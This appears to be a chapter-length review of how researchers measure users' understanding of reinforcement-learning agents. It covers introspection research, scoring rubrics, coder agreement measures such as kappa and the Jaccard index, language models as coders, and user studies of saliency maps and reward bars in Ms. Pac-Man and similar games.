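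They find that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did not meet these conditions. Some questions were about things that had never been in the person's mind, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. People could answer other questions from general knowledge without consulting their memory. In most of the studies, too much time had also passed before people were questioned.

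The two sides also disagree about an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint earlier, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one.

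Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the real hint, and that those who did not mention it had experienced the solution as a single step. The two accounts are quite compatible, because people who reached the solution all at once had no intermediate thoughts to report, so they named the cause that seemed most plausible.

Under better conditions, reports can be very consistent with behaviour. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement. The reason fitted the placement in all but two of 1,962 trials. This doesn't show that people knew where their reasons came from.

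Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between wrong reports and incomplete ones. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". In Smoke's 1932 experiments, people learned to recognise examples of a concept, but 20 to 25 per cent of the successful learners described it badly, usually too broadly. Nearly all of them could still draw two correct examples from memory. Similarly, a viewer who writes "it eats pills" may have noticed far more. Borgman drew the same conclusion from the students who could not describe the library catalogue.

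Another experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss suggests a way to measure what a description leaves out. People wrote down the rule they were using to sort items, in about eight words on average. A week later they sorted the items again from their notes, and strangers sorted them using the same notes. The writers' second sort matched the strangers' sorts more closely than it matched their own first sort, so they had originally known something they did not write down. Researchers could give a user's description of an agent to someone who has never seen the agent and ask that person to predict its moves. If the user predicts much better than the stranger, the description has left out part of what the user knows.

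"Please describe the strategy of the AI agent" is a risky prompt by Ericsson and Simon's standards, because it asks for a general account instead of a memory of a particular moment, and they warn that people fill gaps in such accounts by inference. Inference contaminates people's reports of their own past thinking, but researchers want to know what viewers infer about an agent, since a mental model has to cover situations the viewer has not seen. The researcher still cannot tell whether the viewer already held the belief or made it up to answer the question. A follow-up about one clip, such as "Why did it turn back here?", would at least show whether the viewer can connect the general account to something in the video.

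### Overrated understanding

People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. They first taught participants what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

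Viewers of clips may be especially prone to this. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* explains that people who understand what they can observe wrongly assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. Someone who has watched the agent eat four power pills may feel they know how it decides, when they know only what it did on those occasions.

The illusion distorts people's judgments of their own understanding, so it affects confidence and satisfaction ratings more than descriptions of the agent. Writing a description helps counter the illusion because people notice what they cannot explain. Huber and colleagues had participants describe the agent before rating their confidence, which should make overconfidence less of a problem than if they had given ratings straight after the video.

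Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. A strategy such as "go for the power pill, then wait in the corner" is more like a procedure than a mechanism. So users are probably less overconfident about an agent's strategy than about how its network chooses an action, though their experiments did not involve agents.

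### How explaining changes the user's understanding

Asking people to explain something can also teach them about it. Hoffman and colleagues cite many studies in which learners understood material better after explaining it to themselves, and they count this as an advantage of retrospection. This is useful if the aim is to help users, but it complicates measurement, because the participants will have thought harder about the agent than an ordinary user would.

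Mai and colleagues noticed this in their own study, where predicting the agent's decisions before watching them led students to construct their own explanations. The researchers came to regard the prediction step as part of the explanation they were giving, although AAR/AI is a method of assessment.

In Ericsson and Simon's model, putting thoughts into words changes a person's thinking only if the person has to report something they would not otherwise have attended to. The list of six objects in the Ms. Pac-Man study may have this effect. A viewer who ignored the cherries in the first video then sees "cherries" on the list, and may look for them in the second video. Huber and colleagues showed the agents in random order, which spreads this effect evenly across the three agents but does not remove it.

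Describing the agents may also affect the rest of the study. Participants in every group described the three agents before comparing them in pairs and choosing one to play on their behalf, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But by then they had spent time working out each agent's strategy, and users who have only watched the clips might choose less well. Researchers could test this by letting half the participants skip the descriptions.

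## Scoring what users say

To compare groups of users, researchers have to turn descriptions like "it eats pills and avoids ghosts" into numbers. They use *content analysis*, which means sorting text into categories by fixed rules. Each category is a *code*, such as "avoids ghosts", and a *codebook* lists the codes and explains when to apply them. A coder reads every description and marks the codes that fit. The researchers then score each description by comparing its codes with what they believe to be true of the agent.

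### Counting what a user shares with an expert

Hoffman and colleagues suggest a method that works for any system. The researcher breaks both an expert's explanation and the user's explanation into concepts, relations and propositions. In their example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft"). The score is the percentage of the user's concepts, relations and propositions that also occur in the expert's explanation.

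They think this percentage could indicate how complete the user's mental model is, but as they word it, it measures correctness. A user who writes only "it eats power pills" scores 100 per cent if the expert agrees with that one statement. To measure completeness, the researcher has to divide the number of statements the expert agrees with by the number of propositions in the expert's account.

### A weighted rubric

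*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) presents a rubric written for one agent, which controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one object on the map in each round. Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, picked out passages that seemed to reveal participants' mental models and agreed on a first set of codes, which two of the team then revised. The paper reports 18 codes, but its tables list about two dozen, several of which carry no points.

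| What the user writes about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It acts consistently, by some general rule | 25 |
| It maximises its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large forts to small ones | 12.5 |
| It prefers targets with more health | 12.5 |
| It leaves enemy tanks alone, or does little to protect allies | 10 |
| It expects penalties that it has no reason to expect | 10 |
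| It looks ahead to future rounds | 5 |
| It becomes reckless when it is about to die | 5 |
| It has some other objective, such as minimising threats | −15 |
| It tries to preserve itself | −15 |
| It protects its allies | −5 |
| It picks off weak targets | −5 |
| Only particular decisions, with no general rule | −2 |

The first five rows cover the four basic concepts, which are worth 25 points each. One concept, the preference for large and healthy targets, is split across two rows. A user who mentions all four concepts gets 100, and the bonuses can raise this to 135. When the researchers tried other values for the bonuses and deductions, the comparison between groups hardly changed.

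A user can lose points under this rubric for describing something the agent really did. One participant correctly predicted a move by reasoning that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A user who generalized from that move would miss the 12.5 points for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets and lose another 5 for saying that it "picks off weak targets".

### Sorting ideas into groups

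Huber and colleagues used a simpler system in 2021. A coder from outside the team found 67 concepts in about 400 descriptions of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents. For example, one participant wrote that the agent mostly avoided ghosts while eating normal pills, and did not seem to chase them even after eating a power pill. The coder recorded this as "prioritizing normal pills", "avoiding ghosts" and "do not care about blue ghosts". The researchers then merged similar concepts into 16 groups.

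Before the study began, two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote down what they thought each agent's strategy was. The team used these answers to mark each group as correct, irrelevant or wrong for each agent. A description gains a point for every correct group it mentions and loses one for every wrong group. Writing the answers beforehand makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results, but the team still had to decide afterwards how they applied to the groups, because the groups came from the participants' descriptions.

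For the power pill agent, the 16 groups divide like this:

| Correct (+1) | Irrelevant (0) | Wrong (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Eats power pills | Eats normal pills | Ignores power pills |
| Ignores normal pills | Makes ghosts blue | Avoids ghosts |
| Ignores ghosts | | Moves towards ghosts |
| Ignores blue ghosts | | Eats blue ghosts |
| Ignores cherries | | Avoids blue ghosts |
| Focuses on Pac-Man | | Eats cherries |
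| Stays in corners | | Moves at random |

Some concepts belong to two groups. A user who writes that the agent goes for power pills to eat ghosts gains one point and loses one, while a user who writes that it goes for power pills but does not eat the ghosts gains two.

Four of the seven correct groups are about things the agent ignores. Mai and colleagues' study suggests that people seldom mention such things unless asked, which is probably one reason scores were so low. The best group of participants averaged 2.13 out of a possible 16 for the three agents together.

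### Scoring the choice of objects

The same participants also chose up to three objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They gained 1 point for each object that was the agent's goal or source of information. Pac-Man's own position counted as a source of information for all three agents. Participants lost half a point for each object that was related to the agent's rewards but not a focus of the agent, and 1 point for each object unrelated to the rewards. Anyone who chose more than three objects got zero. For the power pill agent, participants gained a point each for choosing power pills and Pac-Man, and lost a point for any other object.

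In their 2023 study of counterfactual states, Huber and colleagues let participants choose only two objects and replaced the sum with a single point for each agent. Participants got the point if they chose the agent's key object, either alone or with Pac-Man.

| Choice for the power pill agent | 2021 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Power pills and Pac-Man | 2 | 1 |
| Power pills | 1 | 1 |
| Pac-Man | 1 | 0 |
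| Power pills and ghosts | 0 | 0 |
| Ghosts | −1 | 0 |
| Normal pills and cherries | −2 | 0 |

The 2021 rule distinguishes a user who is half right from one who is completely wrong, but it also gives a point to someone who chooses only Pac-Man. The 2023 rule does not give that point, but it scores "power pills and ghosts" no higher than "normal pills and cherries".

Scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable, even as percentages. Huber and colleagues report that participants who saw their counterfactual states reached 50 per cent of the maximum, compared with 37 per cent in the 2021 study. Some of this difference may come from the change of rule, since someone who picked three objects at random for the power pill agent would average −1 in 2021, whereas nobody could score below zero in 2023.

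### One description under several schemes

Suppose a participant watches the power pill agent and writes:

"It goes for the power pills and skips the normal ones. It stays near the corners. It runs away from ghosts, but it doesn't chase them when they're blue."

Under the 2021 scheme, the description scores 3:

| Statement | Group | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the power pills | Eats power pills | +1 |
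| Skips the normal ones | Ignores normal pills | +1 |
| Stays near the corners | Stays in corners | +1 |
| Runs away from ghosts | Avoids ghosts | −1 |
| Doesn't chase blue ghosts | Ignores blue ghosts | +1 |

The participant then chooses "power pills" and "ghosts" from the list of objects, which fits the description well. That choice scores 0 under both the 2021 and the 2023 rule, even though the same beliefs received a respectable score as text.

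To illustrate Hoffman and colleagues' method, suppose an expert writes that the agent seeks power pills, ignores normal pills, ignores ghosts, ignores blue ghosts and stays in corners. The participant mentions all the expert's concepts, so the concept score is 100 per cent. Three of the participant's four relations match the expert's ("seeks", "ignores" and "stays in", but not "runs from"), so the relation score is 75 per cent. Four of the five propositions match, so the proposition score is 80 per cent. The disagreement about ghosts lowers only the last two scores, and only the propositions show that it concerns ghosts.

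Anderson and colleagues' rubric describes the tank agent's strategy. Half of the 100 basic points, for example, are for how that agent chooses its targets. A new agent in a new game therefore needs a new rubric, so scores from different studies rarely measure the same thing.

### What counts as the right answer

In the example, the participant loses a point for saying "it runs away from ghosts". Whether they should depends on the *ground truth*, the answer that researchers treat as correct. Researchers could take this answer from the agent's reward function, its behaviour or its Q-values.

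The statement that the power pill agent avoids ghosts is wrong about what the researchers trained it to do, because the agent earns no reward for avoiding them. It may still be right about the agent's behavior, which somebody could check by counting how often the agent turns back when a ghost approaches. It could also be right about the Q-values, since an agent that gets caught collects fewer power pills later. Huber and colleagues note that the agents without an extra penalty implicitly learn to fear ghosts, because they lose future reward when they are eaten. But under their scheme, a user also loses a point for writing that the regular agent avoids ghosts.

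The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning, and that they used the different reward functions to approximate it. For example, an agent trained to collect power pills might not attend to the pills on the screen the way a person would.

The four basic concepts in the tank game's rubric describe how the designers wanted the agent to act. Anderson and colleagues then discovered an unintended pattern in the agent's Q-values, which predicted large penalties for harming allies even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option.

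The cause was the training method, called SARSA. A deep Q-network updates its estimates using the *best* action in the next state, but SARSA uses the action the agent will actually take there. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random in order to explore, and some of these random moves hit allies. Suppose that the agent has a 5 per cent chance of hitting an ally in every future round, that each hit costs 100 points, and that γ is 0.9 as in the study. If the game never ended, the expected penalty would be:

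0.05 × 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 × 9 = 45

The Q-value of even a perfectly safe attack would then include −45 for harm to allies. After training, the agent stops making random moves and no longer incurs this penalty, but the estimate still includes it.

A viewer who sees only the agent's moves is unlikely to discover this, because the agent spares its allies, as it would if its estimates were accurate. The inaccurate estimates may have influenced some choices indirectly, since the researchers describe the agent as "paranoid about extending its life too long", but a viewer couldn't trace those choices to their cause.

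A user who reports only what is visible can score 75 points under the rubric. The answer "It always attacks enemies, and it prefers the biggest and healthiest ones" gets 25 points for consistency, 25 for attacking enemies and 25 for the two preferences. It misses 25 points for not mentioning the aim of maximising the score, and such a user is very unlikely to get the 10-point bonus for noticing the dread. All eight participants who noticed it had seen reward bars, which display the agent's expected penalties, as had 36 of the 46 who mentioned maximising the score.

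A user who describes the agent's behaviour accurately should get full marks for it, even if they leave out the Q-values. Users' knowledge of the Q-values should be scored separately. It is worth measuring because a mistaken Q-value could lead the agent to make strange decisions in unfamiliar situations. With separate scores, a user who writes "it isn't worried about hurting its allies" would be marked wrong about the Q-values but keep the credit for describing the moves accurately.

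If researchers add the two together, an explanation can raise scores by displaying facts that the rubric counts. The 2021 scheme has the same problem. "Focuses on Pac-Man" is correct for all three agents, and the saliency maps showed this focus. Huber and colleagues found that participants who saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions, mainly because they mentioned it. These participants had learned something true about the agents, but they did not necessarily understand more about the strategies they were asked to describe.

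### Whether two coders would agree

A score also depends on the coder. Suppose one coder marks the invented description as above, with five groups. A second coder overlooks the remark about corners and adds "makes ghosts blue", because the participant mentions blue ghosts. The second coder also has five groups, but the description scores 2 instead of 3.

The *Jaccard index* divides the number of codes that both coders marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Here they share four groups and marked six between them, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

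*Cohen's kappa* also counts the codes that both coders left out, and then corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agree on 14 of the 16 groups, marking four as present and ten as absent, so observed agreement is 0.875. Each coder marked 5 of the 16 as present, so by chance both would mark a group as present with probability (5/16)² and as absent with probability (11/16)², giving an expected agreement of about 0.57. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.71. In a real study, researchers would use many descriptions and preferably calculate kappa separately for each code.

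Raw agreement of 88 per cent looks much better than either figure because most codes are absent from most descriptions. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues chose the Jaccard index for this reason in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026). Their codebook had 72 codes and a typical message received two, so coders could agree on about 97 per cent of the codes just by leaving them blank. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.93 and a Jaccard index of 0.88 for two coders of 32 open survey answers.

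When a code is rare, kappa can be low even if the coders agree on almost every description, and one match fewer can lower it sharply. If two coders each find "stays in corners" in five of 100 descriptions, and three of those descriptions are the same, they agree on 96 descriptions in all, but kappa is only 0.58. With two matches instead of three, it would be 0.37. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) mentions an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to unbalanced categories.

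For the tank game, two researchers independently coded 20 per cent of the answers, and one of them then coded the rest alone. Anderson and colleagues reported agreement above 80 per cent on the Jaccard index in their 2019 paper and 90.2 per cent in the later journal version. That is high, but 20 per cent of 124 participants is only about 25 answers. Eight participants in the whole study mentioned the agent's dread, so a sample of that size would contain one or two examples. The overall agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the coders could recognise the rarest and most interesting ideas.

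One person coded all the descriptions in the 2021 Ms. Pac-Man study, so nobody can calculate agreement between coders. Using an outsider was sensible because they had no stake in the result. If this coder tended to overlook remarks about corners, every group of participants would lose points about equally, and comparisons between groups would be more reliable than the scores themselves. But participants who saw saliency maps may describe the agent in different words, such as what it "looks at", and the coder's interpretation of those words could shift that group's average.

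### Language models as coders

Adding a second coder used to take many more hours of work. Language models can now read hundreds of descriptions with little human effort, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare them with human coders. None of these studies used descriptions of reinforcement-learning agents, but the tasks are similar.

On simple yes-or-no codes, recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 political science coding tasks of 100 texts each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two coders. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except the oldest scored between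 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

The models' labels also tended to vary on the same texts as the students' labels, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models came close to that level, though two small ones got worse. For agent descriptions, a rule for mixed cases might specify whether "it eats a few normal pills on the way" counts as eating normal pills or ignoring them.

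With more codes, the results are more mixed. Liu and colleagues had five models and three trained people apply their 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The average Jaccard index was 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model, which is poor by the usual standard. However, when an independent expert compared human and model codings without knowing which was which, the expert preferred the human one in 51.5 per cent of the 515 cases with a clear preference, no better than chance. The best model won 58.8 per cent of its comparisons with people and the worst won 37.3 per cent.

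For some codes, the human coders agreed with each other, but the expert sided with the models. For example, the coders had agreed to apply "Planning an entire lesson" narrowly, and the expert thought they had missed cases. Another expert might have sided with the coders, but the example shows why high agreement doesn't prove that coding is correct. The same applies to agreement among models. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' free-text answers with a median kappa of 0.88, and the researchers stress that this agreement establishes reliability, not validity against human judgement.

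The models in Liu and colleagues' study did worst on codes that depend on unstated intentions. For one of these, tiered scaffolding (adjusting support to pupils' levels), the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the disputed human codings but only 27 per cent of the models'. In users' descriptions of an agent, "eats power pills" should therefore be easier for a model to code than "ignores blue ghosts", which a user may only imply.

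Language models can also help find the codes, as the outside coder did with the 67 concepts. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-5 with people who developed their own categories for open survey answers. Agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 depending on the question, where 1 means that two coders grouped the answers identically.

Careless answers, which are common in online studies, are also hard to score. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three language models on German survey answers and found that they had trouble with responses that had no real content. If a model classifies "good strategy, nice game" as a claim about the agent, the participant is scored for a belief they never expressed. In the same study, language models that weren't trained for the task were not necessarily better than older automatic methods.

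People therefore still need to check the coding. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), two models coded each answer, a third settled their disagreements, and two of the researchers then confirmed or corrected the result. The researchers calculated kappa separately for each theme, which reveals weak codes that an average would hide. But the two reviewers could see the models' codes while they worked, and people often accept a plausible suggestion they would not have made themselves. Their agreement with the models may therefore be higher than if they had coded the answers from scratch.

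## How well users describe and predict agents

In the tank game, Anderson and colleagues tested whether people could describe the agent's method and predict its next move. The 124 participants were Oregon State University students who weren't majoring in computer science and had never taken a course in AI, though 78 per cent had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games.

At each decision, the agent chooses a target in one of the four quadrants around its tank. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to its allies or its own tank. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. Attacking a large fort may therefore earn the agent more points now but leave the tank too weak to earn many later.

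Every participant saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move. The control group saw only the move, while the other three groups also saw an explanation of it: one group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. At the end, participants described the agent's method, and the researchers scored the descriptions with their rubric.

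### Better descriptions

Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variances imply that it scored about 23 points higher, on a rubric where the four basic concepts earn 100. But scores varied so much within each group that a random member of the group with both displays would outscore a random member of the control group only about 70% of the time.

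Anderson and colleagues also pooled the groups to isolate the effect of each display. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). People who saw saliency maps, with or without reward bars, also scored higher than the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the people who saw both displays, so they don't show that either display works on its own.

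The two displays seem to have drawn attention to different things. Of the 13 participants who mentioned that the agent looks ahead to later rounds, nine had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it becomes reckless when it is about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. These numbers are small, though. About half of all participants saw each display, so each split would be at least that uneven by chance about one time in seven. The evidence of a difference is stronger for the agent's unfounded fear of harming allies, which only participants who had seen reward bars noticed.

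In the control group, which had no explanation, experience with strategy games correlated at 0.44 with the description score. In the two groups with reward bars, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. The bars may have given newcomers information that experienced players could work out from the moves. Experience hardly correlated with prediction in any group.

### No overall gain in prediction

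None of the displays clearly made people better at predicting the agent. Accuracy depended far more on which decision they were predicting. Nearly everyone was right when the map held a single enemy fort, but on some other decisions no group did better than guessing. Nobody seemed to improve over the 14 decisions.

At three decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. At one of them, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant with both displays reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points) and chose the wrong quadrant. The rubric gives points for that belief, so it would have raised this participant's description score while lowering their prediction score.

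Reward bars helped people predict the agent's strange habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At one decision, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and many of them expected the agent to shoot a tank that was threatening a friendly city. The two groups with reward bars did best at all three decisions that involved an enemy tank. But when the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, nobody in the group with only reward bars predicted it. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

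The written reasons suggest why the bars did not help more often. People with reward bars often tried to imagine which bars would appear after the move. Those with only the bars did this at 3.5 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for people with only saliency maps. The bars-only group also mentioned what was on the map least often, at 9.1 decisions compared with 11.6 in the control group. Their time was limited, and they may have spent too much of it on the bars.

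### The cost of more explanation

Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that measures workload on six scales. People who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a medium-sized difference. The group with both displays reported more time pressure than expected from the separate effects of the two displays.

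Their actual times fit this, because at every decision they took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each display added on its own. In the conference paper, Anderson and colleagues report that people in this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten in the other three groups together. However, this group also had up to four rows of saliency maps to read, while the group with only saliency maps had one. The study can't separate the effort of combining two displays from the effort of reading more maps.

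### Imitating the agent or inferring its goal

People predicting an agent's move on a new map have to generalize from what they have seen it do. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing this. In imitation, a person finds the most similar situation in the summary of the agent's behavior and expects the same action. In goal inference, the person works out the agent's goal and then which action would achieve it.

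Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each approach and used an algorithm to choose the summary that best allowed that program to reconstruct the agent's policy. In simulations, a summary chosen for one program usually worked poorly for the other. They then showed the summaries to 147 people and asked each to predict the agent's action in nine new situations.

Some participants saw an agent moving across a grid of coloured tiles and had to work out each colour's fixed value. The others saw an agent choosing among four treatments for simulated HIV patients with six blood markers. The researchers disguised the medical names so that nobody could use medical knowledge.

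| Setting | Summary chosen for imitation | Summary chosen for inferring the goal | Guessing | Programs with their own summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45% | 33% | 25% | 67–78% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% | 78–100% |

People did better than guessing but much worse than the programs. In the setting with patients, the summary chosen for imitation helped significantly. This fits what people wrote afterwards about their method, where 78 per cent described some kind of imitation, such as comparing blood tests, and only one person described inferring a goal.

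On the grid, 27 per cent of participants described inferring a goal and 15 per cent described imitation, while the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring a goal predicted 66 per cent of moves correctly, while the 11 who described imitation predicted 27 per cent. The groups are small, and people who found the task easy may have described their method more clearly. Still, anyone who knows that the agent favours blue tiles can work out its path from almost anywhere on a grid. Some people looked for irrelevant patterns, such as a tendency to move to the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only colour mattered.

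In the patient results, most participants stated no view of what the agent was trying to achieve, yet they predicted better than chance. People can therefore score above chance on a prediction test by recognising familiar situations, especially if the test states resemble the ones in the summary.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked participants directly about the agent's goal. For each pair of rewards, such as eating power pills and eating normal pills, participants said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent between them. Someone guessing among these three answers would be right a third of the time.

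The study included two experiments, one with 127 people using a simulated motorway and one with 159 people using Ms. Pac-Man. The motorway agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. For example, "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Half the groups saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and half saw situations sampled at random from the agent's play. Within each half, one group watched videos and the other saw still images with reward bars.

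Reward bars improved the rankings in both experiments (p < 0.02 on the motorway, p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues think combining the explanations may help when two priorities are close. For "Fast and Furious", 55 per cent of people with both explanations answered correctly, compared with 44 per cent of those with reward bars and random situations. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, 31 per cent of the best group answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

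The bars had a large effect because they suited the task very well, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the chart showed how much of each reward the agent expected. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also used the agents' Q-values, which the bars display, to decide on the correct ranking. People who read the chart correctly would score well even if they had no idea how the agent would behave in a new maze.

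The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because the groups with bars saw still images instead of videos. The still images probably put those groups at a disadvantage by showing less of the agent's behaviour, though they also gave people time to study each situation.

### Naming the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents: one to eat normal pills, one to eat power pills and blue ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing.

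The 100 participants each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | What the user sees | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | A text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
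| Optimal Action Description | A sentence stating its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

A recording of the agent playing was by far the best explanation, but people still often confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent was pursuing normal pills, about as many people thought it was pursuing power pills and ghosts as identified its goal correctly.

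People's accuracy with the reward forecast (TRD Summarisation) came largely from one goal. They recognised the agent whose goal was to die in half of cases, because it was the only one that had negative expected rewards. They averaged about 30 per cent on the other three goals. People given the action description chose "survive" more than any other goal, whichever agent they saw, so their 46.5 per cent accuracy on the survival agent may overstate how much the description helped. They may have been reluctant to believe that an agent would try to lose.

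People can score low even when they understand the explanation, because each question was about a single moment and "the agent moves left" fits several goals equally well. Towers and colleagues did not measure how well an expert could do with the same information, so the highest possible accuracy is unknown.

### How a saliency map can point to the wrong goal

With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the agent pursuing normal pills was pursuing power pills and ghosts, that the agent pursuing power pills and ghosts was trying to survive, that the agent trying to survive was pursuing power pills and ghosts, and that the agent trying to die was pursuing normal pills.

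Towers and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between what people consider important for a goal and what the network relies on. SARFA highlights whatever most influences the agent's next action. Users then have to infer which goal would make the highlighted objects important to them. A highlighted ghost, for example, fits the goals of hunting ghosts, surviving and getting caught. If the network relies on objects that people would associate with another goal, many of them will make the same mistake.

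This is plausible, but the evidence that people were consistently misled is weaker than it looks. The overall accuracy of 22.5 per cent is not reliably below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If everyone had guessed, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that the correct answer was not the most common one for any of the four goals. The clearest case of people being misled is the agent trying to die, where 37 of 100 answers were "normal pills" and no other goal got more than 25. The study gives stronger evidence that the maps gave people no usable information about the goal.

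### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Video from training | Reward forecast | Action description | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
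| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

People were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38 per cent of those answers were correct. With saliency maps, they were this confident 188 times and did no better than guessing.

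When people watched the video, their more confident answers were more often right, except for five answers at the lowest confidence level. For the other three explanations combined, confidence gave almost no indication of accuracy. People were right 29 per cent of the time when they were confident or neutral, and 28 per cent when they were not confident. Towers and colleagues also report that greater confidence went with lower accuracy for the action description, but this result depends mainly on nine answers at one end of the scale and 48 at the other.

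Ratings of the explanations as a whole were not much better as a guide to accuracy. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the action description at 3.50 and of the video at 3.56, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast led to the second-highest accuracy but received the lowest score on every rating. Towers and colleagues suggest that people found it too technical.

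Septon and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos ranked the agents' priorities much less accurately than people who saw reward bars, but they were about as satisfied, with averages between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. In the motorway environment, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups.

Researchers still use such ratings as evidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.63 for whether explanations helped people understand the agents and 4.00 for whether people felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. Given Towers and colleagues' results, asking people whether they feel able to predict an agent is a poor substitute for asking them to predict it.

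### Where the tests disagree

In the results so far, explanations that helped users describe an agent, predict what it will do or name its goal have not consistently helped with the other two. This suggests that the three tasks don't all measure the same understanding.

| Test | Displays of expected reward | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the agent (Anderson and colleagues) | Better | Perhaps slightly better |
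| Predicting its next move (Anderson and colleagues) | Better at some decisions, worse at others | Better at some decisions, worse at others |
| Ranking its priorities (Septon and colleagues) | Much better | Not tested |
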